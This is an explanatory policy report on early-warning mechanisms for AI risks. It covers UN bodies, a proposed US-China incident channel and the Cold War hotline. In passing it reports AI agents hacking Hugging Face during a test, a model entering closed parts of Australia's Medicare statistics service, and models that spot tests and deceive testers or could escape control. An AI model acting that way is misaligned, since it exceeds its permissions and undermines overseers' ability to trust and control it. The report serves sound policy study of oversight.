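# Early-warning mechanisms for emerging AI risks in international forums

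## What an early-warning mechanism does and what is missing for AI

An early-warning mechanism is a standing arrangement that gathers signs of a developing danger, checks them, and alerts those who can act before the harm spreads. Governments run such mechanisms for disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents, financial crises and famine. For artificial intelligence (AI), they have only parts of one: a few laws that oblige companies to report accidents, some public databases of incidents, and expert panels that publish every few months. Diplomats and researchers disagree about who should combine these parts and in which international forum.

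Most concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which can write, program and increasingly operate a computer with little supervision. A company in one country trains such a model and customers around the world use it, so faults or misuse can surface anywhere.

### From signal to response

*Early warning system*, the definition used by the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR), gives such a system one purpose, to let people take timely action before a hazardous event. UNDRR divides the work into knowledge of the risk, monitoring, communication of the warning, and preparedness. That division works well enough for storms, because the weather service that spots a storm also issues the warning. With AI, a company usually sees the danger first, and a government has to warn everyone else. It therefore helps to treat reporting as a separate step and divide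 the work into five: detection, reporting, checking, alert and response.

Detection means noticing that an AI system can do something dangerous or has done it. A seismometer records an earthquake whether or not anyone is watching, but AI has few such instruments. Signs of danger appear in safety tests, logs of how staff use a model, user complaints or a victim's computer network, and a person has to decide whether an odd result matters.

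That person, or their employer, then has to tell someone outside the organization. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and shows that this step requires decisions about who reports to whom, whether the law requires them to report, whether they may stay anonymous, whether events that caused no harm count, and what the recipient does with the report.

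Checking establishes whether the danger is real and how bad it is. For AI, this usually means reproducing the behaviour, which takes access to the model and people who know how to test it. Checkers can make two kinds of mistake, false alarms, where an alert has no real danger behind it, and misses, where nobody sends an alert about a real danger. If checkers demand more proof, false alarms become rarer but misses become more common.

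An alert is a checked warning sent to named recipients. It passes between contact points, the offices in each state or company that send and receive alerts at any hour. UNDRR asks that warnings be "authoritative, timely, accurate and actionable". The last requirement excludes many possible warnings. For example, a water company could not act on a notice that some model has "concerning cyber capabilities".

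Response is whatever the recipients then do, such as repairing software, blocking an account, delaying a release or withdrawing a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download) once its developer has released it. Some responses are therefore possible only for a limited time, and if the danger lies in the model itself, the most effective one may be possible only before release.

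Lead time is the time between an alert and the point at which acting no longer prevents the harm. A hypothetical case shows how the steps use it up. Suppose a company's new model can use a flaw to break into a type of controller that runs water pumps in forty countries. Criminals with a different model will find the same flaw on day 60. Repairing the controllers takes ten days, so the utilities must start by day 50.

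| Day | Step | What happens | Days left to start repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | During internal use, the model breaks into a controller for the first time | 50 |
| 12 | Detection | An engineer reading the logs notices | 38 |
| 26 | Reporting | The company's lawyers clear a report to the national regulator | 24 |
| 40 | Checking | Government testers reproduce the attack | 10 |
| 47 | Alert | Ministries agree on the wording and warn contact points abroad | 3 |
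| 52 | Response | The recipients find out which utilities own the controllers, and repairs begin | −2 |

No delay in this example is long by the standards of a legal department or a ministry. The longest is two weeks, but the repairs still start two days too late. If the regulator had passed on the company's report unchecked on day 26, the lead time would have been 24 days instead of three, but forty countries would have received a warning that might have been wrong.

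### Signals, hazards and incidents

In the pump example, the engineer's odd log entry is a signal, which is any unchecked piece of information suggesting that a danger may be developing. Most signals come to nothing. Once the government testers have reproduced the attack, they know that they have an AI hazard, an event or condition in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. If a criminal uses such a model to reach the pump controls and an operator happens to pull the cable before any harm is done, that is a near miss, an event in which a safeguard or luck narrowly prevents harm. If nobody pulls the cable and a street floods, it is an AI incident, an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm.

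The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, drew the line between harm that has happened and harm that might happen. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) counts as harm any injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or other legally protected rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The AI system may cause the harm directly or indirectly. Experts and officials took more than 18 months to agree on this wording, according to *Name it to tame it*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site.

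A serious incident is one grave enough that it must be reported, and the threshold depends on the jurisdiction. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a paper from the AI policy non-profit The Future Society, compares several definitions. The EU's AI Act requires something like a death, serious harm to health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A city permanently losing its waterworks would meet that last threshold, though a flooded street might not. California's law, SB 53, has a different list, which includes a model evading its developer's control.

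Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those test results were signals, since they left open whether the danger was real. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) reports an incident from the summer of 2026, when AI agents in a test by the company OpenAI hacked the online platform Hugging Face. An incident comes too late to warn its victims, but it is also a signal for every other country where people use similar systems.

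### Three gaps

On 4 December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries met in a closed session in London to work out what is missing from early warning for AI risks. They came from governments, frontier AI companies, universities and civil society, including people from the OECD, UNESCO and national AI safety institutes. The session took place at the seventh Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law. The Future Society ran it and published an anonymised account. Together, that account and UN documents point to gaps in information, membership and timing.

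The information gap arises because companies use new models in their own research before releasing them. According to The Future Society, new abilities and dangerous behaviour often first appear during this internal use, and outside documentation requirements did not cover it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of scientists that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, found in its preliminary report that companies largely design the safety tests for their own products. Apart from some disclosures that the law requires, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, so governments have no large public sector where they could look for the same signs themselves.

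The companies themselves do not have a complete picture. Bengio and colleagues found that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a developer's own tests can miss a dangerous ability. After release, businesses that build a model into their products see effects that the developer does not, and The Future Society notes that confidentiality clauses typically prevent the two from seeing each other's data. The developer of an open-weight model may be unable to observe its users at all. Requiring every company to report everything it knows would therefore close only part of the information gap.

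The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence measured the membership gap in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) by counting which countries had joined each of seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, from the OECD's AI principles of 2019 to a ministerial declaration in Seoul in 2024. Seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) belonged to all of them, and 118 belonged to none.

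The seven countries are the members of the G7. One of the initiatives in the sample was a statement by G7 ministers, so no other country could have taken part in every initiative, which makes the figure weaker evidence than it looks. China is not among the seven, although Chinese and American companies together develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The figure of 118 is more informative because it includes 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the group of Western and similar states.

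The figure of 118 is also getting old. The scientific panel repeated it in July 2026, crediting the UN's trade and development body, without offering a new count. That same month, all 193 member states had seats at a UN dialogue on AI in Geneva, the first international AI forum to include them all, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. But a seat at a two-day meeting does not give a state a contact point or a right to be told about a dangerous model.

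The absent countries also lose the chance to give warnings, not just to receive them. The panel reports that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that works through mobile-money platforms in local languages. Testers in London or San Francisco are poorly placed to notice such a scam. The people who are well placed live in countries that mostly had no part in the sampled initiatives. The panel adds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, so they could report what they saw but would need someone else to check it.

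The Athens participants said that AI incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. These channels mostly reveal incidents after the damage is done, because a plaintiff needs an injury and a reporter usually needs a victim who will talk. In the pump case, the rest of the world would learn of the flaw from the news on day 60 or later.

This finding is the judgement of a selected group at a session whose organiser campaigns for international "red lines" on AI, and The Future Society says the points in its account were not a consensus. The account also doesn't count incidents by how they surfaced. An incident that a company quietly reports to a regulator and fixes may never enter the public record, which makes the press look more important than it is. But *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's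 agency for digital technology, had reached a compatible view, finding that few tools address real-world incidents at scale. People from safety institutes and frontier companies, some of whom attended the session, would also be among the most likely to know if a large volume of early, confidential reporting were going on somewhere.

### The evidence dilemma

Even if all three gaps were closed, governments would still have to decide how much proof to wait for. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Governments that act early may lock in a useless or harmful rule, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to those risks. The UN's scientific panel goes further, saying that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to use it.

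Part of the trouble is that AI models keep changing. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Even a careful study of what models could not do at the start of that period would have been out of date by the end. Some of the evidence may also stay weak however long anyone waits, because tests reveal less about a model that behaves differently when tested.

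Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, trace the dilemma to the usual method of judging risk, which multiplies the likelihood of an event by its severity. For many AI dangers, nobody can estimate either with confidence. One may know that a model helps with certain kinds of hacking without knowing how many more attacks will follow across an economy. They recommend putting less effort into prediction and more into resilience, which means reducing vulnerabilities and limiting how far a harm can spread. Resilience and early warning work together, although resilience is sometimes treated as an alternative. If the utilities could repair their controllers in three days rather than ten, they would have until day 57 to start, and the alert of day 47 would have reached them in time.

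The Athens participants split over the same dilemma. Some wanted companies to plan for plausible incidents before deployment, because certain harms spread fast and cannot be undone. Others replied that such requirements are burdensome and speculative, and that politicians who impose them will struggle to defend them against charges of overreach. A warning mechanism is a partial compromise, because a warning is a much smaller step than a ban and can reasonably rest on thinner evidence. A regulator who would never halt a product because of one engineer's log entry might well call a counterpart abroad about it. But each false alarm takes up staff time and makes recipients less willing to believe the next warning, so whoever is responsible for the checking step faces a milder form of the dilemma when deciding on day 26 whether to speak now or wait for the testers.

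Countries could warn each other about emerging AI risks through four kinds of arrangement: a forum open to every state, a direct channel between two powers, regional blocs and coalitions of willing states, and networks of technical bodies. Supporters of these arrangements disagree about what should trigger a warning, whether those who see a danger first will report it, whether a group with many members can act quickly and keep secrets, and whether warnings lead to action.

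## The case for a forum open to every state

Supporters of a forum open to every state, such as a United Nations body, first argue that an AI danger can spread far. In April 2026, AI developers and large technology and financial firms began using unreleased models to search common software for weaknesses. Within weeks the models had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets. They also found a 16-year-old flaw in a video-processing program used worldwide. Automated tests had run the faulty code five million times without catching it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the episode in its preliminary report of July 2026 and adds that the developers let only a selected group of organizations use the models.

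A ministry in Zambia may run the same software as a bank in New York, but the ministry could not use the models to check its own machines unless it belonged to that group. The developers had a good reason for the restriction, since the models could have helped attackers just as well. Anyone who installs a repaired program is also safe from the flaw, wherever they live. Still, private companies chose who would hear about flaws first, and no international rule entitled any government to be included. According to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI that works independently of human control is a danger that "none can contain alone".

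Rich states with their own testing institutes would treat a UN warning as one source among several, but many other states have no other source. The UN's advisory body sampled seven initiatives and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them, so those countries had no such group to warn them. The panel also notes that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A friendly government might pass a warning on to them, but it would have no obligation to do so.

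Supporters also argue that a warning carries more weight when the recipient has a seat in the body that sends it. If the US government announced that a Chinese model could break into power grids, many governments would wonder whether it was protecting American companies, and a Chinese announcement about an American model would raise the same doubt. The panel has two members each from the United States and China, and one each from Russia, Iran, Israel and India, so it would be hard to dismiss a finding they share as one side's propaganda. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who is the other co-chair, told reporters in July that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work. According to a United Nations transcript, she said that scientists from every region looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place". Ressa was presenting her own panel's work, but the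 members did reach broad agreement on some contentious statements, including that AI models can deceive the people who test them.

### The panel and the Dialogue

The UN already has two bodies that could grow into an early-warning mechanism, a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on AI governance. In the speech that launched the dialogue on 25 September 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres called the panel "the world's early-warning system and evidence engine". He said it would help people tell signal from noise, anticipate new challenges and make informed decisions, and that policymakers everywhere would have the same information to work from. He spoke during a series of meetings at which, according to *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025), senior officials and industry figures told the Security Council and the General Assembly that AI needed more international scrutiny.

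Guterres claimed a lot, but nearly all of it concerns knowledge, which is only one of the four parts of an early-warning system as the UN disaster-risk office defines it. He did not explain who would alert whom in an emergency.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325, had created both bodies a month earlier, on 26 August. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General holds an open call for candidates and recommends a list to the General Assembly, which appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees may not serve, and candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflict of interest. The members elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

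Their main task is to write an annual report that synthesizes existing research and is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They may also issue thematic briefs when they think it necessary, set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It lasts at most two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. The panel presents its report there, delegates discuss themes such as safe systems, human rights and open-source software, and the two co-chairs write a non-binding summary. The resolution does not contain the words "incident" or "warning", and it limits both bodies to non-military AI.

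The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, after the first in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, have a larger job than their predecessors because they must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the panel and the Dialogue. The review falls in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and the Assembly may then decide whether both continue on the same terms.

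The nearest model for the panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Both panels review other people's research and inform policy without prescribing it. The AI panel reports every year and had full discretion over what went into its preliminary report, whereas the IPCC takes five years or more over a full assessment, and governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. Weather services use satellites and overnight forecasters to warn of individual hurricanes, while the IPCC explains how hurricanes will change over decades. The UN has founded an equivalent of the IPCC for AI, but most countries have nothing like a weather service for it.

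### What the panel can see

The panel had little time to write its preliminary report. Its members took up their posts in February 2026, wrote the text in about six weeks and used figures through May. At the launch on 1 July, Ressa said that May already felt like a while ago in this field. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

The panel acknowledges that it depends heavily on the companies. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain levels of risk, but they set those levels themselves and nobody outside verifies them. Without the kind of independent assessment that medicines and aircraft must pass, the panel writes, assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It describes the institutions that could carry out such assessments as embryonic.

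The panel discusses what it calls continuous measurement, a way to learn what happens after a model's release. Developers could share anonymized patterns of how people use their models, and regulators could combine these with incident reports and users' own accounts. One obstacle is that developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. The panel lists a coming duty under EU law to report incidents and two independent incident databases, run by the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It observes that mature, dangerous industries have routinely expanded such databases.

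The panel also considers where governments, scientists and frontier developers should talk regularly. It finds the existing venues, from AI summits to standards bodies, "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and calls a UN platform "one promising option" that would complement them. The panel's case for a universal forum is much more modest than Guterres's, and it concerns dialogue, not early warning.

### Incident reporting in Geneva

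Delegations from 163 countries came to the first Dialogue, so about 30 UN members did not attend. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. Some speakers raised incident reporting. In a United Nations transcript of a session on safety, one asked for "minimum practical compatibility" between countries in how they classify risks, test systems and report incidents, with poorer countries free to introduce the rules in stages. The ITU's account of the meeting records that developing countries need help with evaluations and incident reporting. It quotes Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research studio Digital Futures Lab, who called the lack of oversight capacity one of the "least-discussed" divides in AI.

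UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's office for digital technology, lists four areas of emerging convergence among delegations, drawn from the co-chairs' summary. Early warning of AI risks is not one of them. The co-chairs saw growing agreement that AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity; that gaps in computing power, data and skills persist and need investment; that human rights, and especially children, need protection; and that no government or company can govern AI alone. The fourth area also includes support for the UN as a "distinctive convening platform" because of its universal membership.

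These priorities reflect who attended. The speaker who wanted compatible incident reporting also pointed out that Africa attracted only 3% of the world's investment in data centres in 2024. A delegate from a country with few data centres and little money for testers has good reason to spend a two-day meeting on access to AI. Early warning will have to compete with that concern in any forum open to every state, a drawback that supporters of universal membership seldom mention. The two aims overlap, since a country that gains people who can test AI systems can also check warnings about them.

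### Proposals since Geneva

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that executives of three leading AI companies briefed the Council amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control. All three executives and Bengio asked for some form of incident reporting or disclosure. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes their proposals.

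| Speaker | Proposal | Step it would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism | Reporting |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Rapid, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents; secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts share new vulnerabilities and threats | Reporting and alert |
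| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A notification system for incidents significant to global security; ways for states to assess frontier models and verify commitments | Reporting, checking and alert |
| Clement Delangue, Hugging Face | Measures such as mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did | Checking |

The heads of companies that would have to file the reports asked for a reporting system, but their proposals differ in ways that would matter to anyone building one. Amodei's threshold, significance to global security, would leave out most of what Bengio's common definition might cover. Altman wants secure channels, while Delangue wants the wider world to see the records. Agents from Altman's company, OpenAI, had hacked Delangue's, Hugging Face, that summer. The victim of an attack wants to see the logs, while a company that has found a weakness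 would rather tell only those who can repair it.

The proposals also do not clearly favour a forum of all states. In Xinhua's account, none of the four named a body to run the system. A small group of governments could operate most of what they described. Bengio departed furthest from the idea of such a forum by calling for governments to license frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. The Security Council has only 15 members, but its decisions can bind every UN member, so it is one of the few UN bodies that could impose a duty to report. Five of its members can veto such a decision. The News International reports that one of them, the United States, rejected international controls on AI at this meeting, while China called for shared governance.

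Two days earlier, Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's minister of science and technology, and Rebecca Finlay (2026) published *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*. The two had led the Geneva discussions on safety, and they want independent testers to examine new AI systems before release, developers to publish their safety protocols, and someone to monitor incidents after deployment and report them clearly. They also propose "no regret" actions that the UN could take immediately. It should give the panel's evidence a formal channel into the Dialogue's negotiations before May 2027, because scientists and diplomats, they write, now work on separate tracks. It should also draw up a common safety baseline from existing documents, such as the OECD's principles and the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, and set up a trust fund like the IPCC's so that poorer governments,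 researchers and civil society can attend.

Bogantes Zamora and Finlay say the world needs incident reporting, but they don't list it among the things they think the UN can do immediately. They had just chaired the discussion and write that they appreciate the constraints of working at the UN level, so their list looks like a realistic estimate of those constraints.

On 23 November 2026, at the close of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible, independent oversight. He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also argued that protections remain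 fragmented and that governments too often "are playing catch-up", as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports.

Guterres's most useful remark for early warning was about near misses. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports his argument that if countries were more open about near misses and serious incidents, they could learn from each other's experience and would not have to face every danger alone. Countries can learn as much from a near miss elsewhere as from an accident, and they can do so before anyone gets hurt. But if an operator disconnects the system in time to prevent a flood, other countries will hear about it only if the waterworks or the developer decides to tell them.

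It is unclear whether states will act on the call. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so the deadline falls to his successor. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also asked for stronger institutions to respond to AI risks and for regional pools of the processors that run AI. Any of these might help a country use a warning, but a contact point costs far less than a pool of processors because it needs a telephone, a few trained people and a list of who runs the pumps.

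### An annual report as a warning

An annual report is too slow for many of the dangers that worry the Security Council. In the pump example, the utilities had to start repairs by day 50. The panel took about six weeks just to write its preliminary report, a pace its co-chairs considered very fast. A flaw discovered the day after publication would have had to wait until 2027.

Supporters can answer that thematic briefs exist for this purpose, and that a working group of five could write about one danger much faster than 40 people can survey a whole field. The panel plans briefs on "pressing issues as they arise", but its examples are subjects such as the environment, child safety, space and financial markets, which need careful study more than speed. The legal basis for the briefs is also less firm than the panel suggests. The panel reads the resolution as allowing briefs in addition to the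 annual report, but the text provides for one annual report "including thematic briefs". A government that disliked a sudden brief about its own companies could argue that the panel should have saved it for the next annual report.

A better defence of the annual report is that some dangers develop slowly enough for a yearly warning to help. On CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent has to reproduce known software weaknesses, the best models' score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. A government that learned of this trend early could prepare without knowing which flaw an attacker would use. In the pump example, the alert went out on day 47, but repairs began only on day 52 because the recipients first had to find out which utilities owned the controllers. If a UN report had persuaded ministries to list the owners the year before, repairs could have begun on day 47 and finished on day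 57, three days before the criminals found the flaw. The report would have served as early warning, though somebody else would still have had to send the alert.

Consensus makes the panel cautious as well as slow. Ressa told reporters that readers were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists from different backgrounds settle on what all of them can accept, and the most contested findings need the most evidence. This guards well against false alarms but makes the panel more likely to miss a new danger, since the first sign is usually one odd result that most experts doubt. The panel's authority comes from the same caution, so it could not simply lower its standard of proof for urgent cases, but it could label a brief as provisional, as a doctor tells a patient about a suspicious scan before the biopsy.

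At the launch, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the panel, which is barred from prescribing policy, had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. He noted that the US government had taken two models, Mythos and Fable 5, out of use and had restored them only the night before. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicize the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa added that a report without recommendations is usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

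Their answer is persuasive for an annual report but less so for an alert, which should tell its recipients what to do. An alert might say, "Disconnect this type of controller until you have repaired it," and a government could call that advice policy. In practice, the line between describing a risk and recommending a response is unclear. The panel writes that incident-reporting frameworks "need to account for attribution and operational control", meaning that they should establish which system acted and who was in charge of it. This is effectively a recommendation, and no government seems to have been harmed by it. The panel could probably describe a danger and the known ways of reducing it without breaking its mandate.

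The exclusion of military AI is harder to work around. The panel understands its mandate to exclude chemical and biological misuse where this concerns the military domain. But a model that can help a terrorist make a pathogen can also help an army make one, and the first signal will rarely show which of them is using it. Under a strict reading of the mandate, the panel would have to stay silent about some of the gravest dangers, and states that guard their military secrets have reason to insist on that reading.

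The most serious objection is that neither body can compel anyone to disclose information. The panel synthesizes existing research, so it learns only what developers and independent researchers choose to publish. It would never see the engineer's log entry in the pump example. The UN General Assembly gave the panel no right to question a company or examine a model.

Defenders of the universal approach see this as a fault in the present mandate that states can correct. The panel says it is ready to take on new tasks if member states set them, and they could do so in the review that begins in 2027. Before the Dialogue first met, Camelli and de Mooij of New York University's Center on International Cooperation published a design for it, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), with chapters on why the UN must lead and how to make the process inclusive and "action-orientated".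 A universal body can also have stronger powers than the AI panel has now. Members of the World Health Organization, for example, have a legal duty to report certain outbreaks.

New tasks would need money, but the resolution tells the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources" and invites voluntary donations. Guterres opened the July briefing on the panel by welcoming a change to the UN's budget rules. The old rules had required the UN to return unspent funds that it had never received because members had not paid their dues. An organization with such unreliable funding would struggle to staff a warning desk day and night, although the cost would be small compared with what AI companies spend on a single model.

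The forum could gain new powers only with the consent of particular states. General Assembly resolutions do not generally bind members, let alone companies, so a duty to report would have to come from a treaty or from national laws. A law in El Salvador or Estonia, whose ambassadors chaired the Geneva meeting, could not force a laboratory in California or Hangzhou to disclose its internal logs. A forum of 193 states depends almost entirely on the United States and China for information about the leading models, and the United States has told the Security Council that it rejects international controls.

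## The case for a direct channel between two powers

The United States and China could set up a direct line and use it to warn each other without the consent of the other 191 members of the UN. Their companies develop almost all the leading models, so these two governments are the best placed to hear about a dangerous one. In the pump example, an official could have called the other capital on day 26 with the company's unconfirmed report, without waiting for several ministries to agree on the wording.

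A direct line could also keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. In June 2026, during what was meant to be an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If the model had instead entered a Chinese power company's network during a dispute over Taiwan, the engineers there would have seen a fast intruder coming from the United States, and they could not have told whether it was a runaway experiment or the start of a war. A call from Washington at that point would not have proved that the intrusion was an accident, since a real attacker might make the same call,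 but it would have given Chinese leaders a reason to wait and someone to ask for help in shutting the model down.

Both governments have said they worry about losing control of AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Axios that talks before the September summit covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). Two Chinese ministries cited the danger of AI escaping control as a reason for proposing export controls on 23 AI-related technologies (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). Neither country gains if a criminal gang learns to make a pathogen, so the two might share warnings about such threats even if they shared nothing else.

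### From New York to Shenzhen

On 20 September 2026, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent described this as a communication channel, not a treaty, and the American trade representative said that export controls on AI chips were not up for negotiation. China's official account listed AI among the subjects discussed but omitted the American proposal. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI. However, officials from both countries had met in Geneva to discuss AI risks in May 2024.

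The leaders agreed within the week, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. On 25 September the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term. But the next day China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced a channel for "AI incidents", seventh on the list of eight outcomes in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The different names may not matter in practice, but they suggest that the two governments have probably not yet agreed on what counts as an incident.

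A week later Bessent told Axios that he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. Both presidents had just announced one, so his plan to propose it probably means that they had agreed to have a channel and left its contents for later.

Bessent gave his fullest account on 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). They would also compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in charge. He did not commit to slowing AI development or give a date for opening the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

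Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is open.

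On 26 September, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody outside the talks knew which incidents would justify using the channel. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes found the same gap and several others.

| Question | What the governments have made public |
|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | "Serious" ones that affect national security, in Bessent's words; no threshold and no examples |
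| Who staffs the line? | Nothing |
| How fast is a reply due? | Warnings should be prompt; no deadline for a reply |
| What follows an alert? | Nothing about a duty to explain, to help or to shut a model down |

The negotiators may have settled more in private. If they have not, the first duty officer to receive an alert will have to improvise.

### What Washington and Moscow built

The best-known precedent came out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when a message between the American and Soviet leaders could take half a day to arrive and be decoded. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. The link, popularly remembered as a red telephone, was a set of teleprinters joined by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language,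 which gave translators a text to work from and leaders time to think. Operators sent test messages every hour so that each side would soon notice if the line had failed.

The two leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, apparently by mistake. American carriers sent aircraft towards the ship while Soviet vessels were following the fleet. President Johnson used the line to tell Premier Kosygin what the aircraft were for, and Kosygin replied that he had passed the message on to Egypt's president. Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria. The hotline let each government know what the other meant, though it did not make them friendlier.

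Until the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War on 30 September 1971, neither had a list of events that obliged it to use the hotline. Under the agreement, each side must notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. It must also do so if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference. The side whose weapon is involved must try to make it harmless. The agreement also names the hotline as the main means of sending urgent messages. It therefore covers, at least in outline, three of the four questions that remain open for the AI channel.

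It is hard to say how well the 1971 duty worked, because a successful notification might still be secret. One discouraging episode came on 9 November 1979, when computers at the American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed exercise data into the live system. Officers recognized the mistake within minutes. Five days later, after the American press had reported the alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to say how dangerous such errors were. It is debatable whether the 1971 agreement's rule about unexplained events covered this kind of false alarm, but the rule had not prevented an unpleasant surprise for Moscow.

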